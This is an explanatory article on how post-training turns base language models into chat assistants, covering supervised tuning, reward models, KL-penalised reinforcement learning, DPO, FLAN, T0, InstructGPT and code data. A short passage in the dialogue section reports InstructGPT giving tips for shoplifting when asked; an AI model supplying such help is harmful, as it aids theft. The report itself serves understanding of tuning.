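# What instruction tuning and human feedback add to a base language model

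## How a text predictor becomes a chat model

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each token (a word or a fragment of one) is to come next. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token in a huge collection of web pages, papers, books and code, which produces a base model. ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants began as base models. Their developers then trained them further on instructions with answers, sample conversations, and judgements about which of two replies is better. This further training is called post-training, or tuning for short, and researchers disagree about how much it adds.

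To generate text from a base model, a program draws one token from the probabilities the model computes, appends it to the passage and repeats. The output is a likely continuation of the document so far, which for a question is not always an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, because a page that opens with one geography question could well be a quiz.

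Lambert also gives a real example, in which he prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant breeding and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by tuning Llama 3.1, replied to the same words with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both models produced the right name, so in this instance the fact was already in the model before tuning. Tuning changed the rest of the output, including where it stopped.

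### From next-token loss to the chat template

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the pretraining loss is

loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the training loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Training lowers the total through millions of small parameter changes. Whether a statement is true affects the loss only to the extent that the people who wrote the text tended to write true things. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should have information about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers.

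The boundary between a base model and a tuned one has blurred. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a phase on selected data that *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes as a bridge to post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and lists instruction-formatted text among the usual ingredients. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one case in full. Its base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and then 100 billion in mid-training, where the team deliberately included instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. Base models of this kind have therefore already been trained on many questions with answers.

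Supervised tuning on instructions uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but different data. Each training example is a conversation in a fixed layout called the chat template. Special tokens mark the start and end of each message, and a label identifies its role as system (standing instructions from the developer), user or assistant. When a person types a question, the software wraps it in the same markers and adds the one that opens the assistant's turn, so the likely continuation is a reply. The model also learns from these examples to end its turn with the closing marker, and generation stops there.

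One more detail separates this stage from pretraining. Developers usually mask the prompt, so that only the tokens of the reply y count towards the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The model thus practices only answering the user, not predicting what the user will type. Tuning also changes the parameters in smaller steps. For OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised tuning. The model's behavior can still change quickly. In an exercise that accompanies Lambert's book, a base model with about one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers and then stops.

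### Comparisons and the reward model

*Prompting, Instruction Finetuning, and DPO/RLHF*, a Stanford lecture by Sharma, lists several limits of training on demonstrations. A request for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper has no correct answer to imitate. The token loss also treats all errors alike. If the demonstration calls *Avatar* a fantasy TV show, "adventure" and "musical" are equally wrong in place of "fantasy", though a reader would forgive only "adventure". People also sometimes write poor demonstrations. Judging behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) points out that evaluators can give useful feedback on behaviour without being nearly optimal at it themselves, whereas a learner that infers its goal from demonstrations struggles to outdo the demonstrator.

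So the next step collects comparisons. The instruction-tuned model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the instruction-tuned model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. The usual link between these numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

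P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of 2 points means that the first reply should win about 88% of comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a reward has meaning only relative to other replies to the same prompt. For each pair the training loss is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), which falls as the model scores the chosen reply further above the rejected one.

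The data behind these scores are noisy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model also predicts human approval, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that what people rate highly can differ from what is good.

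### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last of the classic steps, the model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the algorithm maximises reward without any other constraint, the model can lose the variety in its replies. Korbak and colleagues show that expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the single best-scoring reply, even if the scores capture human preferences perfectly. Experimenters have seen early signs of this collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where the text became repetitive and less fluent.

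The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Write π₀ for the model at the start of this stage and π for the model in training. The aim is then to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the replies that π generates. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those same replies; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. In the classic pipeline, π₀ is the instruction-tuned model, not the raw base model, so the penalty keeps π close to a model already trained on demonstrations.

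This problem has an exact solution, which both Korbak and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues give:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned model's probability for a reply is proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

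Suppose a starting model has just three possible replies to the question about France, and β = 1.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | 0.70 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 27.4% |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | 0.25 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.847 | 72.3% |
| "Lyon." | 0.05 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.3% |

The products add up to 2.554, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. A larger β penalizes movement away from the starting model more heavily, so the probabilities change less. At β = 2, the three replies end at 50.1%, 48.6% and 1.3%. At β = 0.5, the full sentence gets about 95%. As β approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%, which is the same collapse as before.

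Because the formula multiplies the starting probability, a reply that starts at zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Actual language models give every token some small probability, so in practice the problem is replies that are very unlikely, not impossible. A reply with a starting chance of one in a billion needs a reward about 20.7β higher than that of a nearly certain reply to become equally likely. The algorithm also learns only from replies that the model writes during training, so it can't reinforce a reply that never appears. Supervised tuning doesn't have this limit, because its demonstrations can come from outside the model.

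Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so the formula describes the direction of the change fairly well but is poor at predicting a particular model's probabilities. Korbak and colleagues note that the target distribution may lie outside anything the network can represent. The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a change made for one prompt affects others. The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL term often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

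### What has changed since the classic three steps

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages that became the standard recipe: demonstrations, a reward model and reinforcement learning. It used nearly the same methods for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Later pipelines keep the supervised stage but rearrange most of the stages after it.

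Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the ideal solution around, so that the reward becomes β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so that term cancels, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

Developers can minimise this loss directly on stored comparisons, without sampling during training. But DPO can learn only from preference data, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes. Other reinforcement-learning methods can use any reward, including one from an automatic check of whether the final answer to a maths problem is right or a program passes its tests.

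Human feedback has also come to depend less directly on people. Olmo 3 goes through supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the comparisons used in Olmo 3's DPO stage. A heuristic supplied 125,000 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, choosing the preferred and rejected responses from a pool of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs were multi-turn. People's preferences still influence such a model, but largely through the judge, which was itself tuned.

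Developers now also alternate between training stages. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes training a small model on another model's outputs, then applying DPO, then alternating reinforcement learning with short supervised stages. Its developers see the supervised stages as adding targeted capabilities and the reinforcement learning as sharpening them. Lambert reports that the developers of several large 2026 models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3, tuned nine or more specialist models and trained a single model to match them all. Pretraining can still take most of the effort. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days up to the finished base model and about 9 for post-training. Lambert expects post-training's share to keep growing at the frontier, where reinforcement learning takes up more and more of the computation.

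### Style, ability and three kinds of grounding

There are several views of what a model gains from tuning. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, it gains format and style. Other views are that tuning picks out a character the base model could already simulate, that it adds abilities, or that it connects the model's words to the world.

That last idea depends on the word "grounding", which has several senses. Referential grounding is the connection between words or internal states and the things they are about. "Paris" in the model's output has it if the word refers to the city in France, rather than merely tending to appear near "France". Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking which country is meant when someone says "What's the capital?" without naming one. Factual grounding is agreement with the facts, with a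 source, or with the model's own knowledge. Answering "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France lacks agreement with the facts. Tuning could improve one kind of grounding and leave another unchanged or make it worse. For example, a model might become more accurate but stop asking what people mean.

The claim that tuning changes "only style" means that it alters the wording, length, tone and layout of replies, along with the habit of taking turns, but leaves knowledge and abilities as they were after pretraining. In the worked example, about nine-tenths of the probability that moved went from "Paris." to a longer sentence with the same content, which is a change of style by any standard. The rest came from "Lyon." The tuned model gives a wrong answer far less often, but it has learned nothing about France, since the right answer already had 95% of the probability before tuning. Much of the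 disagreement is over whether to count this gain in reliability as style, as the display of an existing ability or as something new. The claim would clearly be false if a tuned model could do things that no prompt and no amount of sampling could draw out of its base model.

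## What instruction examples and dialogue demonstrations change

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020, could translate a sentence or answer questions about a passage if the prompt included a few solved examples. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot, when the prompt only described the task. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggested that a request without examples may be too unlike the text a base model was pretrained on, so they trained a model on requests.

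### Old datasets rewritten as instructions

Wei and colleagues collected 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. They wrote ten templates for each dataset to turn its entries into instructions. A film review labelled "positive" could become a question about the reviewer's opinion or a request to write a positive review. They tuned LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model from Google, on the resulting examples and called the tuned model FLAN.

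"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested whether FLAN could follow instructions in general by giving it types of task it had not trained on. The paper grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by task type and left a whole cluster out of training each time, so each cluster tested needed a separately tuned model. For example, the model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) had trained on no inference datasets. It had also trained on no paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar.

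With the template that worked best on development data, zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 datasets it also beat GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt. But FLAN beat its own base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks written as unfinished sentences. Pretraining already trains a model to finish sentences, so an instruction adds little on these tasks.

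FLAN's improvement could have come from tuning on many tasks rather than from the instructions. To test this, Wei and colleagues tuned one model on only inputs and outputs ("The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.") and another on inputs preceded by the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. The first comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tested that model with instructions, which its tuning data did not include. The second is better evidence, because they also tested that model with dataset names, as in its tuning, and it still did worse than FLAN.

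The effect of this tuning also depended on model size. Models with 68 and 137 billion parameters did better on unseen tasks after tuning, but models with 8 billion or fewer did worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity.

A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues found no such limit in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They too used 62 datasets in 12 tasks, but held out four tasks at once from a single model, T0: inference, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and choosing between senses of a word. With 11 billion parameters, T0 was about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3, but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. A version with 3 billion parameters also improved.

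Sanh and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. T0's base model, T5, had first learned to fill in missing words, which may be a more effective kind of pretraining. T0's instructions were also more varied, because 36 volunteers from 24 institutions wrote them. The failure of small models in FLAN may therefore come from FLAN's set-up, but Sanh and colleagues did not fully test either explanation.

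The T0 paper also showed how much a base model's score can depend on wording. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten phrasings of one inference task. It scored 58.8% with the phrasing OpenAI had published, but close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, with the other nine. A badly worded prompt could therefore make a base model seem to lack an ability. Tuned models are also sensitive to wording. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, T0's median score rose from 34% to 58% when the researchers removed the instruction.

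### Demonstrations for the requests people make

Few people ask a chatbot whether one sentence entails another. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used requests that customers were sending to its models and others that its contractors wrote. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They wrote the demonstrations and ranked the models' replies.

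The supervised stage used 12,725 training prompts (Lambert gives a round figure of 10,000). Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and customers wrote the rest. There were fewer distinct instructions, because OpenAI made several prompts from one instruction by varying the solved examples included with it. Most demonstrations were short, and half of those for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

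This small dataset worked better on customers' requests than the much larger academic collections. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from the FLAN and T0 data. Contractors preferred the FLAN version to OpenAI's own supervised model 30% of the time, and the T0 version 27% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' use, compared with 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. OpenAI's model had an advantage because the test requests came from the same source as InstructGPT's training data. Even so, the comparison suggests that the range of requests in a dataset can matter more than their number.

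In the supervised stage, token loss was also a poor measure of what people want. The model's loss on unseen demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, which is normally a sign to stop training. OpenAI trained it for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving.

### What each stage added

Contractors compared the models' replies to requests from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, the supervised model, and the RLHF model. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with plain GPT-3, 71% with the prompted GPT-3 and 73% with the supervised model. Better prompting of the base model therefore removed some of InstructGPT's advantage over it.

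In OpenAI's best-known result, people preferred replies from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data gave similar rankings, so the models hadn't just learned the tastes of the people who trained them. These raters found the small model more helpful, but that doesn't mean it knew more or could do more. On HellaSwag, with examples in the prompt, the small InstructGPT scored 56% and the large GPT-3 scored 79%.

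InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the reply should use only the supplied text, GPT-3 added information that wasn't in the text in 41% of replies and InstructGPT in 21%.

Automatic scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, help separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of human feedback. With a question-and-answer prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gave true answers 28% of the time, which rose to 52% after supervised tuning. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 25% to 27%, so most of the gain came from replies that avoided error by giving little information. InstructGPT, which was also trained on human feedback, gave true and informative answers 69% of the time. The size of this improvement depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt also told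 the models to answer "I have no comment" if they weren't certain, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 32% of the time and GPT-3 24%.

All this training took much less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest supervised model and 60 for the largest InstructGPT model, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

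### One request, three replies

Ouyang and colleagues printed several requests, each with GPT-3's reply, a contractor's demonstration and InstructGPT's reply. One request asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe ends by adding the cheese on top, just before baking.

| Writer | Reply |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | An instruction to bake the dish at 350° for 20–25 minutes |
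| Contractor (the target for supervised tuning) | Zucchini, beef, onion, mushroom, peppers, cheese, ketchup, salt, pepper |
| InstructGPT (after RLHF) | The baking instruction, then a list of ten items, including 8 zucchini and 1 pound of ground beef |

GPT-3 continued the recipe instead of writing a list. InstructGPT wrote one, but only after finishing the recipe as GPT-3 had. It also made up the number of zucchini and the weight of the beef, which the recipe doesn't give. This is a single sample for one of five requests that OpenAI chose from 15 to show a range of tasks.

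Human feedback can also introduce new faults. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced a disclaimer that nobody could accurately predict the result, followed by several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their guidelines, which told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. The reward model may have learned to score hedged answers higher in general.

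### Languages and code that were rare in tuning

At least 96% of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English, and very little of it was code. The model still followed some instructions in other languages and some about code. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT also wrote a story in response to a Swedish request, but wrote it mostly in English.

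In another sample, the user asked what a list in a short program does. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. InstructGPT explained the list's purpose, although Ouyang and colleagues note that its explanation wasn't quite correct. They also say that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time.

GPT-3 could evidently process French and had learned something about code. Tuning on English requests seems to have led InstructGPT to follow requests in other languages, without teaching it those languages. The evidence is thin because OpenAI picked these prompts to illustrate the effect and did not measure how often it occurs.

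### Benchmark losses and pretraining data

RLHF also made the models worse at some tasks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension. F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised tuning | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
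|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Part of the loss on the reading tests may come from the style of the answers. If the reference answer is "25 to 44", a full sentence that contains it gets a lower F1 score than the bare phrase. Style can't explain the drop on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing and the score depends on which ending it gives the highest probability.

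OpenAI's remedy was to continue some pretraining during the reinforcement learning. The model then maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(text)]

The first part is the reward with its KL penalty, as before. The second part, weighted by γ, raises the probability of passages from GPT-3's original training data. The final InstructGPT models use this objective. As the last column shows, it recovered most of the losses without much change in contractors' preferences. It worked less well when the prompt contained no solved examples, where InstructGPT scored 15.2 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 27.5.

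On the smallest model, OpenAI tried a stronger KL penalty instead, raising β to 100 times its usual value and using the base model as the reference. The benchmark scores still didn't recover, and the reward fell sharply. The penalty applies only to replies to the training prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't require.

### What dialogue adds

In a conversation, a message can depend on earlier ones. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and then "How many people live there?", the model has to connect "there" with Canberra. It also has to remain the same speaker across turns. Training examples with one instruction and one reply give the model little practice at either.

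Chat made up 8.4% of the prompts used for InstructGPT's comparisons. The illustrative prompts that Ouyang and colleagues give often set up a character for that one conversation, such as Marv, a sarcastic chatbot that answers reluctantly, or an enlightened Buddha. Examples like these train a model to play whatever part the prompt describes. If a developer instead writes a set of dialogues that all feature the same assistant, the model can come to play that assistant by default.

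Dialogue data can also show the assistant declining a request. InstructGPT's training prioritized helpfulness and left refusals for later work. Tuning made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed similar questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave tips for stealing.

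A base model can show many of the habits of a dialogue assistant without any tuning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much planning. The model continued the document as another conversation of the same kind and ended its reply by writing the label for the human's next turn.

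None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the personality that the prompt gave the assistant. The conversations influenced the models' behaviour well beyond the situations they covered, which is hard to explain if the models were only copying a format.

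Small models did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt than without it. Large models, up to 52 billion parameters, did about as well either way. FLAN had shown a similar difference between small and large models.

Askell and colleagues also found a way to keep the prompt's effect without the prompt, which they called context distillation. The original model predicts a text with the 14 conversations in its context, and a new model predicts the same text without them. Training reduces the KL divergence between their predictions, so the new model learns to predict as if the conversations were there. Context distillation worked better than ordinary tuning on the conversations. It also suggests that dialogue tuning works partly by making permanent the behavior that a prompt can already produce.

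They still expected prompting to have limits, because a prompted model may imitate a humble, honest expert and still be wrong about itself. For instance, it may imply that it can book a flight because people in the training data can. To correct this, developers need data about what that model can and can't do.

Google's LaMDA, a dialogue system, started from the same LaMDA-PT base model as FLAN. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) describes the labels applied to LaMDA's outputs, which covered whether a reply was sensible, specific and interesting, whether it broke a safety policy, and how well external knowledge supported it. The specificity label matters because "That's nice" is a sensible reply to almost anything. LaMDA could also use a separate set of tools to look up information beyond what its parameters held.

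### Stage by stage in open models

Developers of some recent models have released enough for outsiders to study each tuning stage separately. Ettinger and colleagues took the Olmo 3 base model through the full sequence of stages twice, once for explicit reasoning (Think) and once for conversation (Instruct). They trained a third version (RL-Zero) from the same base model with reinforcement learning alone. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes the way models use the information they represent, notes that the developers released the 7-billion-parameter model's checkpoints after each stage. Researchers can therefore compare reinforcement learning with and without demonstrations.

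Tuning datasets have grown much larger since InstructGPT. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's procedure, reports 2.1 million supervised examples, about 165 times InstructGPT's total. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and about 137,000 train the model to follow precise instructions. Four mathematics datasets add 270,000. OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote, supplies only about 7,000.

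The base model is the hardest stage to measure fairly. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at each stage and found that base models tended to be unstable when asked questions directly, so the study gave them three worked examples first. Because such examples also teach layout, the study used one version with lists and emphasis and another with the same content but no formatting. Comparing the two can show whether a difference between the base and tuned models comes only from the formatting of the examples.

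SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, also has an open recipe. *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that Hugging Face pretrained the model on 11.2 trillion tokens, then mid-trained it on 140 billion tokens of reasoning. Supervised tuning followed, and then anchored preference optimisation, which, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) summarises the findings on later training stages in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*. Masking the prompt in the supervised loss brought small but consistent gains. Preference optimisation then added 15 to 20 percentage points on instruction-following tests such as IFEval, which checks requirements like a minimum word count. As with InstructGPT, learning from comparisons gave a large improvement over demonstrations alone, though these tests measure compliance with explicit instructions rather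 than people's overall preferences.

SmolLM3 can answer with or without written-out reasoning, and users can switch between the two during a conversation. The first supervised models were very bad at switching, which the team fixed with a new synthetic dataset, IFThink, in which the mode changes from one turn to the next. The team's software had also been deleting users' custom instructions from the training examples. Standard benchmarks did not reveal this error, but people noticed it when they chatted informally with the model.

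## What code paired with descriptions changes

Programmers often explain code in ordinary language next to the code. A docstring says what a function does, comments explain individual lines, and a commit message records the purpose of a change. Programming contests and sites such as Stack Overflow pair problems with solutions. Developers of language models put much of this material into pretraining, largely from GitHub. They also rewrite it as instructions with replies for use in tuning.

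The Python function below simplifies an example in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The text in triple quotes is the docstring. The last line is a unit test, which stops the program with an error if the function returns the wrong result.

```python
def dotted(text):
    """Drop the vowels, make the other letters lower case
    and put a full stop before each one."""
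    kept = [c.lower() for c in text if c.lower() not in "aeiouy"]
    return "".join("." + c for c in kept)

assert dotted("Tour") == ".t.r"
```

The docstring works as an instruction and the code below it as a reply. Unlike a story written on request, this reply comes with a check that a computer can run. The format also suits a base model because working code tends to follow a docstring in real files, so the likely continuation is also what a user would want. For the zucchini recipe, by contrast, GPT-3's likely continuation was another step of the recipe.

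OpenAI built Codex on this principle in 2021 by taking a 12-billion-parameter model related to GPT-3 and continuing next-token training on 159 gigabytes of Python code. To test it, OpenAI wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each give a function's first line and docstring, and ran unit tests on the code the model added. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that Codex, without instruction tuning, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3 solved none. Further training on correct, self-contained functions raised the score to 37.7%.

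### The conjecture about GPT-3.5

By late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models could write out the steps of a problem before answering it, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The original GPT-3 could hardly do this. In *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace the new abilities to stages of training. They credited instruction tuning with the ability to respond to requests and handle new kinds of task, but conjectured that chain-of-thought reasoning was a side effect of training on code.

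Fu and colleagues based their case on comparing models that companies had already released. One GPT-3 model, text-davinci-001, had gone through instruction tuning but was poor at chain-of-thought reasoning. Code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained on both text and code, was good at it. So was Google's PaLM, whose training data also included code. The researchers also thought that the roughly 77,000 instruction examples OpenAI had reported were too few to create a new ability. The Codex data, by contrast, was about 28% the size of GPT-3's original training data.

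Fu and colleagues said that these were correlations and that they had no hard evidence that code was the cause. The released models differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Code-davinci-002 had training data up to 2021 and could process 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3, so OpenAI had probably built it on a different base model whose size and training were unknown. They also thought that code-davinci-002 had very likely had some instruction tuning. If so, its reasoning could have come from the code, the instructions, the newer base model or a combination. GPT-3 also had some ability to interpret code, since it could answer OpenAI's question about a short program about half the time.

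Fu and colleagues suggested comparing an early Codex, Google's T5, and an instruction-tuned version of T5, all of similar size, which nobody had yet done. The comparison would still have been flawed, because T5 learned by filling in missing words and Codex by predicting the next token. Isolating the effect of code requires training models that differ only in the code they are trained on.

### Adding code at each stage

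Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, came closer to this. They started from PanGu, a Chinese base model with 2.6 billion parameters pretrained on 100 gigabytes of text. They pretrained a second model of the same size on a similar 100 gigabytes of text plus 50 gigabytes of Python, then tuned the models on instructions with or without code. The table gives percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, which gives BLEU scores against a reference solution.

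| Test | Text pretraining | Text and code pretraining | Text pretraining, text tuning | Text pretraining, mixed tuning | Mixed pretraining and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 27.0 | 28.7 | 25.2 | 26.1 | 27.1 |
| Science questions | 45.9 | 46.1 | 44.5 | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Analogies | 32.2 | 36.1 | 30.5 | 28.7 | 27.2 |
| Judging code answers | 47.0 | 50.5 | 45.2 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| Writing code (BLEU) | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 24.9 |

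Ma and colleagues concluded that code in pretraining improves reasoning in general, while code in tuning helps mainly with coding tasks. The evidence for general reasoning is weak. The gains outside coding are small, and the model pretrained with code was also trained on 50% more data and used a different vocabulary. On a logic test, it scored 40.90%, compared with 36.36% for the model pretrained without code. All the logic scores in the paper fit a test of 22 questions, which would make the difference one right answer. The model pretrained with code also had an advantage on analogies before tuning, but it did worse than the other model after both received the same mixed tuning.

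On writing code, including code in only pretraining or only tuning gave a BLEU score of about 5, while including it in both gave almost 25. Tuning on code seems to have worked much better when the base model had already been trained on code. But the tuning data included training examples from the same two coding benchmarks in the table, so part of the gain may come from training on examples similar to the test questions. BLEU also doesn't measure whether a program works.

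Ma and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought reasoning, but they supplied the reasoning in the prompt. The text model and the code model benefited about equally. On analogies, the text model's score rose by 37.3 points and the code model's by 36.7. On science questions, the gains were 22.8 and 24.2 points. The experiment did not test whether code helps a model produce such reasoning itself, which was the ability Fu and colleagues wanted to explain.

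In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues reported a larger set of pretraining experiments. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved scores on natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2% and on world knowledge by up to 4.2%. Performance on code rose twelvefold. These results support the view that code in pretraining helps generally, though much less than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 might suggest.

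### Changing the code and its comments

Unlike ordinary text, code has strict syntax, breaks problems into parts, and includes comments that connect it to natural language. Each of these features might help with reasoning. To separate their effects, Waheed and colleagues collected programming instructions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write solutions in ten languages, producing 120,000 pairs of instructions and solutions. They altered the solutions in 13 ways and tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the different versions. Including other variations, they ran 3,331 experiments.

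The first experiment compared untuned models with models tuned on code, on ordinary instructions, or on half of each. One of the two settings with code did best on 64% of natural-language tasks and 86% of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. Two of the four settings included code, so one of them would do best about half the time by chance. The advantage is clear for mathematics and code but modest for natural language.

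Some alterations changed a program's words but not its structure. The researchers renamed variables, removed comments, or swapped in comments from unrelated programs. In one version, GPT-4o-mini added false or absurd comments, such as a warning that the code might summon aliens. Other alterations disrupted the structure, such as deleting all the spaces and line breaks. Structural changes hurt performance more, especially in mathematics and code. Models tuned on obscure or misleading versions often did nearly as well as those tuned on the original code.

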